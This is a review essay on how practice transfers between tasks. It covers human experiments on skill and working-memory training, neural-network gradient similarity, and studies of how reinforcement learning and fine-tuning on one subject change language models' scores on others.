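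They also don't easily explain an experiment in which practice transferred much less than the shared rules would suggest. Logan and Klapp asked people to check sums such as B + 3 = E. At first people counted through the alphabet, and each extra step took them 486 milliseconds. After 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each, an extra step took only 45 milliseconds. Logan and Klapp then changed the ten letters in the problems, and the time per step rose almost to its original level. If practice had made people faster at counting through the alphabet, they should have been faster with any letter.

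Logan proposed that people store each problem they solve and eventually remember the answer instead of working it out. This accounts for the alphabet results, but not for the almost complete transfer in an experiment by MacKay. People who spoke both English and German said the same new sentence 12 times, as fast as they could, and then said it in the other language. They were just as fast as on the previous attempt, although they were now making different sounds. MacKay argued that they could already pronounce both languages so well that only the meaning of the sentence was left to practise, and the meaning was the same in both. If so, transfer depends on which parts of a task practice improves as well as on how many parts two tasks share.

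### Steps smaller than a rule

Taatgen thinks Singley and Anderson predicted too little transfer to Emacs because their rules were too large. A rule for deleting a line includes the key to press, which differs between editors. But in every editor, the user checks that the correction is a deletion, recalls the key and presses it. Taatgen therefore divides rules into primitive elements that each compare two pieces of information or copy a piece of information from one place to another, such as from memory to the hand.

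Tasks with no content in common can share these elements. To count from 2 to 5, a person holds the current number in mind, recalls the next one, checks whether it is 5, and repeats these steps if it isn't. To decide whether a canary is an animal, a person recalls that a canary is a bird, checks whether "bird" is the category in question, and, since it isn't, recalls that a bird is an animal. In Taatgen's model, practice combines elements that often follow one another into larger units. Some units formed by counting don't refer to numbers, so the model can reuse them to answer the canary question. With more practice, the model also forms rules that work only for counting.

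The table compares both models with the students' results. It covers only planning time, because most of the learning took place there.

| Part of the task | Switch | Students | Production rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line | Either to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Making the correction | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
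| Making the correction | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Making the correction | Either to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

The 105 per cent figure means that people who switched were slightly faster than those who had used EDT throughout, probably by chance. On average, Taatgen's predictions differ from the students' results by 6.5 percentage points, and Singley and Anderson's differ by 20. However, Taatgen built the model long after the results were known, and the program rearranges the elements of each new task to match earlier tasks as closely as possible. Some of the transfer to Emacs may also have come from getting used to working at a computer, which neither model includes.

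The model also predicts that the percentage of transfer will fall as training continues, because practice first creates general units and later rules specific to one task. Proteau's aiming experiment fits this prediction, since the people who had practised longest depended most on the conditions they had practised under.

Far transfer is a harder test of the model. Taatgen used it to explain two experiments in which training in working memory or task switching improved performance on the Stroop test, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. According to the model, people learned to prepare for each problem instead of reacting to it. But in the pooled trials with active control groups, working memory training had almost no effect on other abilities. If very different tasks share so many small steps, the model has to account for why far transfer is so rare.

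Adults may have already practised the common combinations of steps so much that a few weeks of training add nothing. Taatgen cites an experiment by Frensch and Geary in which practice at simple addition hardly helped with adding columns of numbers. Frensch and Geary suggested that their participants were already too good at simple addition to benefit. But this explanation would also make the two Stroop results surprising.

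### Routines, capacity and efficiency

In 2019, Gathercole and colleagues proposed that working memory training teaches people cognitive routines, which are new procedures for coordinating abilities they already have. For example, hardly anyone does anything like the n-back in daily life, so people have to learn a routine for it. They should then do better at other tasks that need the same routine, but not at tasks that involve memory without needing it.

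Training could instead increase memory capacity. Suppose a person can hold four groups of items, whatever the items are. If training raised the limit to five, the person would remember more digits, letters and positions. If training taught the person to group digits in pairs, they would remember eight digits but still only four letters. They would be using the same capacity more efficiently, as S.F. did by grouping digits into running times. Some gains in efficiency, such as a quicker way of discarding old items, could help with many tasks. The absence of far transfer is therefore evidence against both greater capacity and broad gains in efficiency.

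*The effects of transcranial direct current stimulation on within- and cross-paradigm transfer* (2020) reports an experiment that helps distinguish these explanations. People practised repeating digits in reverse order, while an active control group practised visual search. The table shows what each explanation predicts for two of the tests.

| What training improves | Reversing letters | n-back with digits |
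|---|---|---|
| General memory capacity | Better | Better |
| Memory for digits | No change | Better |
| The routine for reversing a list | Better | No change |
| Result | Clearly better | No change |

Only the explanation that people learned a routine fits both results. But people improved only slightly at reversing a series of positions, so the routine seems to have depended partly on verbal material.

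*Are Working Memory Training Effects Paradigm-Specific?* (2019) compared training on the n-back with training on complex span tasks. Both kinds of training used letters and positions, and the tests used digits and objects, so differences in material could not explain a lack of transfer between the two kinds of task. The researchers found no such transfer. Even within the same kind of task, the evidence for transfer was strong in only one of four comparisons, the visual n-back, where the data were about ten times as likely if training had an effect as if it had none. For the verbal n-back and both complex span tests, the data slightly or moderately favoured no effect. If people had learned a routine for complex span, the routine should have worked with new material, as it did in Harrison and colleagues' experiment.

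Routines can also explain negative transfer, in which training on one task makes people worse at another. Greater capacity can't explain this, but someone who has learned a routine for one task might use it on another that it doesn't suit. In *Asymmetric negative transfer effects of working memory training*, Ni, Gathercole and colleagues (2023) report negative transfer that differed depending on its direction.

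However, the theory has the same weakness as the identical elements theory unless researchers specify each routine before the experiment. For instance, it isn't obvious whether reversing digits and reversing positions need one routine or two. Researchers also disagree about which material should produce more transfer. Fu and colleagues describe the view that unfamiliar visual material should produce more transfer because it leaves more to learn, but they also cite evidence that verbal training transfers better.

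### How a neural network transfers

A neural network is an AI model that calculates its output from its input using parameters called weights. Training on one example changes weights that other examples also use, so transfer does not require separate rules or routines.

Let $f_A$ be the network's output for example A, and $y_A$ the correct output. The gradient $\nabla f_A$ is a list showing how strongly that output responds to a small change in each weight. The usual training method, gradient descent, reduces the squared error by changing the weights by

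$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y_A - f_A)\,\nabla f_A$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. To find the effect on the output for example B, multiply the change in each weight by B's sensitivity to that weight, and add up the results:

$$\Delta f_B \approx \nabla f_B \cdot \Delta w = \eta\,(y_A - f_A)\,(\nabla f_A \cdot \nabla f_B)$$

The last term measures how similar the two gradients are. It is positive if the two outputs respond to the weights in mostly the same way, negative if they respond in mostly opposite ways, and zero if they depend on different weights or if the effects cancel out.

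In the simplest kind of network, each example is a list of features, and the output is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The gradient is then the list of features. Suppose there are two features, both weights start at zero, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the correct output for every example is 10. The network trains only on A, whose features are (2, 1). The first error is 10, so the weights change by 0.1 × 10 × (2, 1) = (2, 1).

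| Example | Features | Similarity to A | Output after one step | Output after full training on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Training on A helps with B, has no effect on C and makes D worse. Once the network gets A right, its weights stop changing, so B stays at 6 however much longer the network practises A. This suggests one reason more practice might not bring more transfer.

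The more similar two examples' gradients are, the more strongly training on one affects the output for the other, but the effect helps only if it moves that output towards its correct value. If the correct output for B were −10, the rise from 0 to 3 would increase the error.

Transfer is impossible in a network like this if each example is represented by its own separate feature, such as (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for another. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) make this point about networks with a single layer of weights in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*. Such a network behaves like memory in Logan's account, where each solved problem helps only when the same problem comes up again. Transfer is possible in a network with a hidden layer between input and output, because different inputs can produce similar activity in that layer and then share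 the weights that follow it. Training also changes the hidden layer and therefore the gradients, so the formula is accurate only for small steps.

Researchers can calculate these gradients in a network but not in a person, so the formula does not show that people learn this way. To find out whether it is a useful guide to human transfer, researchers have to give people and networks similar tasks and compare the results.

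### Learning to see fine differences

People who practise judging the tilt of a striped patch get better at it, but often lose the gain if the stripes are rotated by 90 degrees. Wenliang and Seitz (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Modeling Visual Perceptual Learning*, reproduced this with part of AlexNet, a network that had already learned to recognise objects. They trained it to decide which way one patch was tilted relative to another, with the two differing by 0.5 to 10 degrees. Training on finer differences led to less transfer, as it does in people, and changed the network's early layers more. The second result seemed to support the theory that this learning is narrow because it alters the brain areas that handle the first stages of vision.

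Later work suggests that transfer can be narrow without changes in the early layers. In *The curriculum effect in visual learning*, Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari (2026) connected every layer of a similar network directly to its output. Training changed these connections about 200 times as much as it changed the connections between layers. When the researchers held the connections between layers fixed, transfer was just as narrow.

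Volk and colleagues think transfer depends on how many visual features the network relies on. The angle of an edge may be enough for an easy judgment, but a difficult one may also require details of texture or contrast, which are less likely to be useful when the picture changes. If so, starting with easy judgments should teach a network to rely on fewer features and lead to more transfer.

The researchers tested this with people and networks. Some practised only on differences of 1 degree, while others practised on 5 degrees and then 1 degree, or on a mixture of the two. Starting with the easy judgments improved transfer in both people and networks. The mixture helped people just as much on average, but it helped networks less. In the mixed group, people who did much better on the easy judgments than on the hard ones early in training tended to transfer more, with a correlation of 0.45.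 Networks that relied on fewer features transferred better, but the researchers had no comparable measure for people. The main transfer tests also differed, since people saw the patches at a new angle and in new places, while networks saw stripes that were twice as fine.

*Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* offers a different explanation. In its experiments, learning failed to transfer when people had not seen or paid attention to anything in the untrained position or at the untrained angle. Neither network can account for this, because both learn only from examples that come with the correct answer, and seeing a patch without one does not change their weights.

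### Shared and separate representations

A neural network represents a task as a pattern of activity in its hidden layer. If two tasks share a representation, learning one can help with the other, but the tasks can also interfere with each other. Musslick and Cohen studied this trade-off in a network with extra units that indicate which task to perform. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* explains that these units learn to suppress the parts of the hidden layer the current task does not need. Separate representations take longer to learn, but they make it easier to do two tasks at once without mixing them up.

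Holton and colleagues tested whether people face a similar trade-off when they learn tasks one after the other. About 300 people learned where six plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. For each person, every plant's winter position was the same angle from its summer position, such as 120 degrees clockwise. Participants then learned six new plants, without being told that a new task had begun. For some people the angle stayed the same, and for others it changed by 30 or 180 degrees. Finally, everyone went back to the first set of plants. The researchers also trained a small neural network on the sequence of plants each person saw.

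Both people and networks did better on first seeing the new plants when the angle stayed the same or changed by only 30 degrees than when it changed by 180. But after the 30-degree change, the networks later wrongly used the new angle for the old plants, as did nearly half of the people. After the 180-degree change, the networks and most people went back to the old angle without difficulty. The networks had represented the two tasks in the same way after the 30-degree change and in completely separate ways after the 180-degree change.

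Holton and colleagues called people "lumpers" if they used the new angle for the old plants and "splitters" if they went back to the old angle. They produced both patterns in networks by changing the size of the starting weights. Networks with small starting weights learned a compact representation based on the rule, while those with large ones relied more on the random patterns they started with. The table gives accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

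| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Small starting weights | Large starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on meeting the new plants | −6 | −21 | −17 | −43 |
| Winter position of a plant with no winter feedback | 81 | 69 | 94 | 59 |
| Summer positions, which had to be memorised | 60 | 67 | 65 | 69 |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule but worse at remembering individual plants, so they had not simply tried harder. The networks show the same differences, but this does not mean that people differ in anything like starting weights. The measure of transfer compares accuracy on the new plants with accuracy at the end of the first task, not with a beginner's accuracy, so a large drop after the 180-degree change could mean that the old rule did harm or only that it did not help. The experiment tested near transfer, since the two tasks differed only in the plants and the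 angle.

Tasks that share a structure can also interfere with each other without any benefit. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), 54 people predicted whether seeds would grow. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on sunlight and water, and for the other on its position on a map. The two tasks alternated unpredictably, and both kinds of information were always on the screen. People whose tasks followed the same pattern got 60 per cent of the answers right during training, compared with 67 per cent for people whose tasks followed different patterns, although the researchers had expected a shared pattern to speed up learning. The gap narrowed with practice, and the two groups did equally well on new examples.

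Musslick and Cohen's trade-off may explain this result, because participants had to ignore the information for one task while using the same pattern for the other, whereas Holton and colleagues' participants saw only one plant at a time. Theories that predict more transfer between more similar tasks do not explain it. Menghi and colleagues also found that a neural network needed more training to separate two tasks when their patterns were similar.

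People and networks may also respond differently to the order of training. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) write that people can learn several tasks one after another with little interference but do worse when the tasks are mixed, while standard networks do the opposite. They reproduced the human pattern by changing a network in two ways. They made its signal for the current task slow to change, so that traces of the previous task remained in the signal when tasks were mixed, and they assigned each task its own part of the hidden layer.

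Holton and colleagues found that learning similar tasks one after another can cause considerable interference in people. In Volk and colleagues' experiment, mixing did people no harm, while the networks did better when the easy judgments came first. That experiment mixed two versions of one judgment and measured transfer instead of forgetting, so its results don't directly contradict those of Flesch and colleagues. But they mean that a training schedule that works well for a network may not work as well for a person, even when both transfer more between similar tasks.

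## Does training an AI system on one skill improve others?

Early game-playing agents often failed on new levels of the game they had practised. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels, to train agents on one set of levels and test them on another. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on those they had practised, and a smaller gap remained even after training on 16,000.

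In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, to imitate experts at 604 control tasks, from Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of them. This showed that one network could learn many skills, but not that the skills helped one another. In a separate test, the researchers left four tasks out of training, then gave the network a few demonstrations of each. Its earlier training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing, which looks very different from the other material.

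Language models have since become much more general than Gato. A single model can now solve competition mathematics, write software and operate a computer. Much of this breadth comes from pretraining, so researchers now ask how further training on one subject affects the abilities a model already has. The experiments below use models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which outside researchers can retrain. The leading models are far more capable and may respond differently.

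### Narrow gains from reinforcement learning

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 tests that covered mathematics, programming, and questions on medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points on the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points on the others.

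The models varied widely, with changes on untrained subjects ranging from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Twelve of the 18 models got worse on untrained subjects, but eight also got worse on the subjects they had trained on. Without the three highest and three lowest results for each, the average is a gain of 1.8 points on trained subjects and a loss of 2.2 on untrained ones, so the overall pattern does not depend on a few extreme models. But the average is a poor guide to how any one model will change. Three of the 18 were versions of one coding model, given the same kind of training. On untrained subjects, the version with 3 billion parameters gained 2.6 points, the one with 7 billion lost 23.3 and the one with 14 billion gained 24.3.

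Some of these swings probably come from how the models write their answers. Before training on financial questions, one model scored 3.3 per cent on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are all yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent, so the scoring program was probably rejecting most of the model's answers because of their format. The drop to 1.3 per cent after training is therefore little evidence that the model lost medical knowledge.

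Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which avoids comparing models with different histories. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in programming, and one in a mixture of other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else combined, although it improved at programming. The programming copy got worse at medical, legal and financial questions. As training continued, the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened and then levelled off. Taatgen's model of human practice predicts a similar pattern.

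The third copy got better at mathematics, which it had not practised, and worse at the kinds of question it had practised. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes everything that mathematics requires, but the copy had no improvement in such reasoning to transfer. It may instead have learned something more basic, such as how to finish an answer within the length limit.

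A different model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in other subjects after training on mathematics. Training on one subject therefore does not always harm the others, even in small models.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's size matters. They trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each training run three times. The models improved at mathematics, including on tests from other sources, but their scores in programming and science hardly changed. The larger models, particularly those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles that give clues about several people and ask for each one's position, nationality and job.

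Tan and colleagues think that intensive mathematics practice may have damaged other kinds of reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the models struggled with the answer format. The mathematics problems required a single answer in a box, while the puzzles required a complete table in a strict computer format, so a model trained on the mathematics problems might solve a puzzle and still be marked wrong. A test that accepted solutions in any format would show whether the models had become worse at logic.

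### Transfer matrices

Researchers can get a fuller picture by training a separate copy of a model on each task and testing every copy on every task. The results form a transfer matrix, in which each entry is

$$T_{ij} = \text{score on task } j \text{ after training on task } i \;-\; \text{score on task } j \text{ before}$$

The entries on the diagonal, $T_{ii}$, are the gains on the practised tasks. Suppose practice at programming raises programming scores by 10 points and mathematics scores by 4, while practice at mathematics raises mathematics scores by 5 and programming scores by 1. The 4-point gain in mathematics is 40 per cent of the gain in programming, but 80 per cent of the gain from practising mathematics directly. Someone who wants better mathematics scores needs the 80 per cent figure, which they can calculate only if somebody has also trained a copy on mathematics. The matrix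 also shows whether transfer depends on direction. In this example, it is much stronger from programming to mathematics.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested how training on one subject affects performance on others. They used six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which mostly means working out what a program will do without running it. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples from one subject each. Training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with direct training.

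The researchers argue that pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so almost any further training brings out abilities the model already has, whereas it has seen far less of the other three subjects and has to learn them. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how often each subject appeared in pretraining, and several of the rarer tasks were also very hard for the model at the start. Difficulty made a difference even within the common subjects, where training on other subjects improved scores on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on hard ones. Comparing rare but easy tasks with common but hard ones would help separate the two explanations.

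From each training run, the researchers kept the version with the best average over all their tests, which would tend to hide any harm that appeared later in training. Another of their experiments suggests that such harm can occur. They trained one copy of the model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The second copy scored higher on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition (21.7 per cent compared with 15.8), but lower on a test of simple programming (73.1 compared with 82.3). Its programming score dropped sharply after about 100 training steps.

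A final copy, trained on all six subjects together, did about as well on each as the copy trained on that subject alone. For any one subject, its training data contained the same 3,000 examples plus 15,000 from the other five, so the additional subjects apparently did little harm.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (August 2026) measured how training a model on one kind of negotiation affected its performance on others. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately in six settings, including dividing up items, haggling over a price, agreeing the terms of a job and scheduling meetings. After training, the model opened with an offer below its target price 78 per cent of the time when acting as a buyer, up from 3 per cent before.

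Training on one game improved performance on games with a similar structure, and training on a game with several issues to settle helped in nearly all the other settings. Training on games unlike any of the rest didn't help elsewhere. Theories based on shared steps would predict these results, including that transfer between two games can be stronger in one direction, since a negotiation over several issues probably includes most of what a simpler one requires. Hua and colleagues then used this pattern to plan how to train a single model for all six settings. The model scored an average of 0.627 on a measure of how well it served the person it represented, about the same as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 (0.625).

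### Broader gains from learning to predict

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports wider transfer from training models to predict how a computer will respond to a command. Suppose a user requests data from a server and passes the result to a second program. If the software needed to run the server is missing, the server can't have started, so the second program receives no data and prints an error. The model has to work through these steps and write the resulting error message.

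In one experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model only on terminal sessions, in which a user types commands and the computer prints text. They then tested its predictions in three other settings: software engineering tools, web search, and calls to outside programs. Another AI model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the real response.

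| Setting | Before | After | Gain | Gain as a share of the terminal gain | Gain as a share of the points still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 | 100% | 21% |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 | 81% | 24% |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 | 83% | 15% |
| Calls to outside programs | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 | 35% | 11% |

The average gain in the three untrained settings was 9.4 points, which is 66 per cent of the gain in the trained one. For Hu and colleagues' mathematics training, the same ratio was minus 58 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 22 per cent for Llama.

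These percentages are a rough guide, because a point in one setting may not represent the same improvement as a point in another. The last column of the table divides each gain by the distance between the starting score and 100. By that measure, software engineering improved more than the terminal sessions the model had practised. The scores also depend on an AI judge, which had different instructions for each setting. The experiment trained the model only on terminal sessions, so it does not show how much the model would have gained from practising each of the other settings directly.

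It is also unclear what transferred. Zuo and colleagues believe the model learned general facts about how computer systems behave, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. But the gains in the other settings appeared within the first 10 of 100 training steps. The starting model had never trained specifically to make such predictions, so it may have quickly learned what the task required, such as reproducing a response exactly instead of describing it. That would improve its predictions in every setting, even if it learned nothing new about computers.

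A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. After practising prediction, the model did better on seven tests in which it had to carry out tasks itself. Its score rose from 33 to 40 per cent on one set of terminal tasks. On a test of choosing and calling software functions, it rose from 62 to 71 per cent, although the prediction training had included no function calls. In the notes it wrote while working, the model also predicted the computer's responses more accurately, at 78 per cent compared with 70.

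However, Zuo and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before the prediction practice, which is like using a passive control group. An active control would be a copy of the original model trained with the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from learning to predict.

Learning to use a tool can also transfer. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 to solve mathematics problems by writing and running short programs. They tested it on three sets of questions, mostly about science and other subjects. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 53.2 per cent. An untrained version averaged 44.7 per cent without the tool and 38.7 per cent with it, so access to the tool lowered scores before the model had learned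 to use it.

The comparison is not exact, because the untrained version had already learned to follow instructions, while the training began from the base model. Many of the science questions also require calculation. One requires finding the pressure of a gas once a reaction has settled, which a short program can do just as it can solve an equation. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the trained model scored only 3.2 points higher than the version without the tool. The benefit probably depends on how much calculation a question involves.

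### The same mathematics problems in two model families

The effect of training also depends on the model. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems had changed Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT in opposite ways. They also fine-tuned copies of both models on 40,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

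| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuning | Gemma before | Gemma, reinforcement learning | Gemma, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
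| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |

After reinforcement learning, Qwen got better at science and planning but worse at using tools, while Gemma did the opposite. Their scores changed in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, though some of the changes were tiny.

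Qwen gained an average of 3.4 points over all 14 tests, but nearly all of that came from a conversation test on which its score rose from 12 to 54. Without that test, Qwen gained an average of 0.5 points and Gemma lost 1.1. The conversation test gives marks for using the same words as a short reference answer, so a model might gain a lot by writing shorter answers.

The difference may come from the models' earlier training or starting ability rather than their families. The Qwen model had only been pretrained, whereas the Gemma model had also been trained to follow instructions. Gemma also started with a higher mathematics score and gained only 2 points, so the training may have taught it little that could transfer. Training both the base and the instruction-following version of each family would separate the effect of model family from that of instruction training.

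Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on strategies. In their mathematical model, a language model first chooses a way of tackling a problem, such as algebra or checking every case, and then carries it out. Training on one problem changes the probability of each strategy on a new problem according to

$$p_{\text{after}}(z) \propto p_{\text{before}}(z) \times \left(\frac{q_{\text{after}}(z)}{q_{\text{before}}(z)}\right)^{c}$$

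Here $p(z)$ is the probability of choosing strategy $z$ on the new problem, and $q(z)$ is the probability of choosing it on the training problem. The exponent $c$ measures how similar the two problems look to the model.

Suppose training raises the probability of using algebra on the training problem from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the probability of checking every case from 0.6 to 0.2. Before training, the model chose each strategy half the time on a new problem. If $c$ is 1, algebra now has a weight of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and checking every case has a weight of 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17, so the model chooses algebra 86 per cent of the time. This helps a great deal if algebra works on the new problem, but if only checking every case works, the chance of choosing the right strategy has fallen from 50 per cent to 14. With $c$ at 0.5, the model would choose algebra 71 per cent of the time, and with $c$ at zero nothing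 would change.

The similarity between two problems determines how much training on one affects the other, but not whether the effect is helpful, as with gradient similarity in a simple network. The effect also depends on which strategies the model tended to use beforehand, so the same training data can help one model and harm another. The formula assumes, among other simplifications, that a model's internal description of each problem stays fixed, and the researchers did not measure $c$ for real subjects before training. It therefore explains how opposite results are possible better than it predicts them.

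Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 33 to 46 per cent. Surprisingly, its programming scores rose less, from 35 to 37 per cent on LiveCodeBench and by 7 points on another test. The AIME gain may be partly luck, because the test has only 30 problems and each kind of training was run only once, but scores on the other three mathematics tests improved too.

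The researchers also checked whether early results predict later ones. They fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted later scores well in mathematics, the trained subject, but less reliably in programming and planning. Steady progress in mathematics is therefore a poor basis for forecasting scores in the other subjects.

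### Fine-tuning on examples compared with reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce someone else's worked solutions, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. Chu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning transferred more widely than fine-tuning. Huan and colleagues also found that it did less damage to existing abilities. Researchers call such damage forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

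Cheng, Huang and colleagues' results seem to show that training on one skill can harm others. After fine-tuning on mathematics, both models lost more than 40 points on the test of following instructions and more than 25 on using tools. Reinforcement learning caused much smaller losses and improved Gemma's use of tools.

One possible reason, based on their strategy model, is that reinforcement learning can strengthen any strategy that leads to a correct answer, while fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning also largely preserves which of the successful strategies the model tends to use. If the worked solutions come from a very different model, fine-tuning on them may displace strategies that were useful for other tasks. Here the solutions came from a larger Qwen model, and fine-tuning did hurt Gemma more than Qwen. In science, fine-tuned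 Qwen gained 14 points, more than it gained from reinforcement learning, while fine-tuned Gemma lost 5.

But the models may have lost much less knowledge than their scores suggest. Both fine-tuned models scored zero on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of recognising false statements. A model that had forgotten everything could still score about half by guessing, so these models were probably not giving answers that the scoring program could read. Two of the tests avoid this problem because they compare the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer and don't require a written one. On those, fine-tuned Qwen gained 0.3 and 16.7 points, and fine-tuned Gemma lost 4.9 and 9.1. Gemma did get worse, but by far less than on the tests that require written answers.

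The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was also 50 times as high for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 14 to 63 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 33 per cent. A fairer comparison would stop both kinds of training at the same gain in mathematics, then measure how each had affected the model's other abilities.

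### New skills or better use of old ones

A model that improves on an untrained test has not necessarily acquired a new skill. It may have been able to solve the problems already, but only occasionally. To check, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times. If the chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Pass@N is the average share of problems in a test that a model solves at least once in $N$ attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning raised Pass@1 but often lowered Pass@N when $N$ was large. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, without widening the range of problems they can solve.

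The table shows what happened when Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-14B-Base before and after its mathematics training.

| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
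| Programming (CodeContests) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Moving boxes (BoxNet) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The model did better on every test with one attempt, but its results with 1,024 attempts are mixed. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the fall in 2024 and the rise in 2025 amount to only two problems each. GPQA has four possible answers per question, and random guessing has a 99 per cent chance of getting a question right at least once in 16 attempts, so the untrained model's 100 per cent is no evidence that it knew the science. The clearest change is on BoxNet, which the model had not practised and could rarely solve at first.

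Even that gain doesn't prove that the model learned something new. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 10 to 64 per cent. The model could already solve the problem before training, but usually needed many more attempts. Training can also raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@N. Suppose a model solves one problem on 50 per cent of attempts and another on 1 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.01 per cent. Average success on the first attempt rises from about 26 to 45 per cent, but average success within 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100 to 55 per cent.

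The solutions show a similar pattern. The researchers collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after mathematics training, and used another AI model to sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, although 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. For one programming problem, the untrained model compared every pair of positions each time, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers. Some of these strategies were probably rare rather than new, because a strategy that the untrained model used 5 per cent of the time would have a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

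Experiments with useless rewards give stronger evidence that training brings out existing skill. Shao and colleagues, cited by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, found that Qwen models improved substantially at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. A random reward contains no information about how to solve a problem, so the model must already have had most of the ability. The effect was much weaker in other model families. If almost any training improves a Qwen model's mathematics, then an improvement after practice at logic does not show that the model learned any mathematics from logic. A copy trained with random rewards would make a good control, but only for models in which random rewards have this effect.

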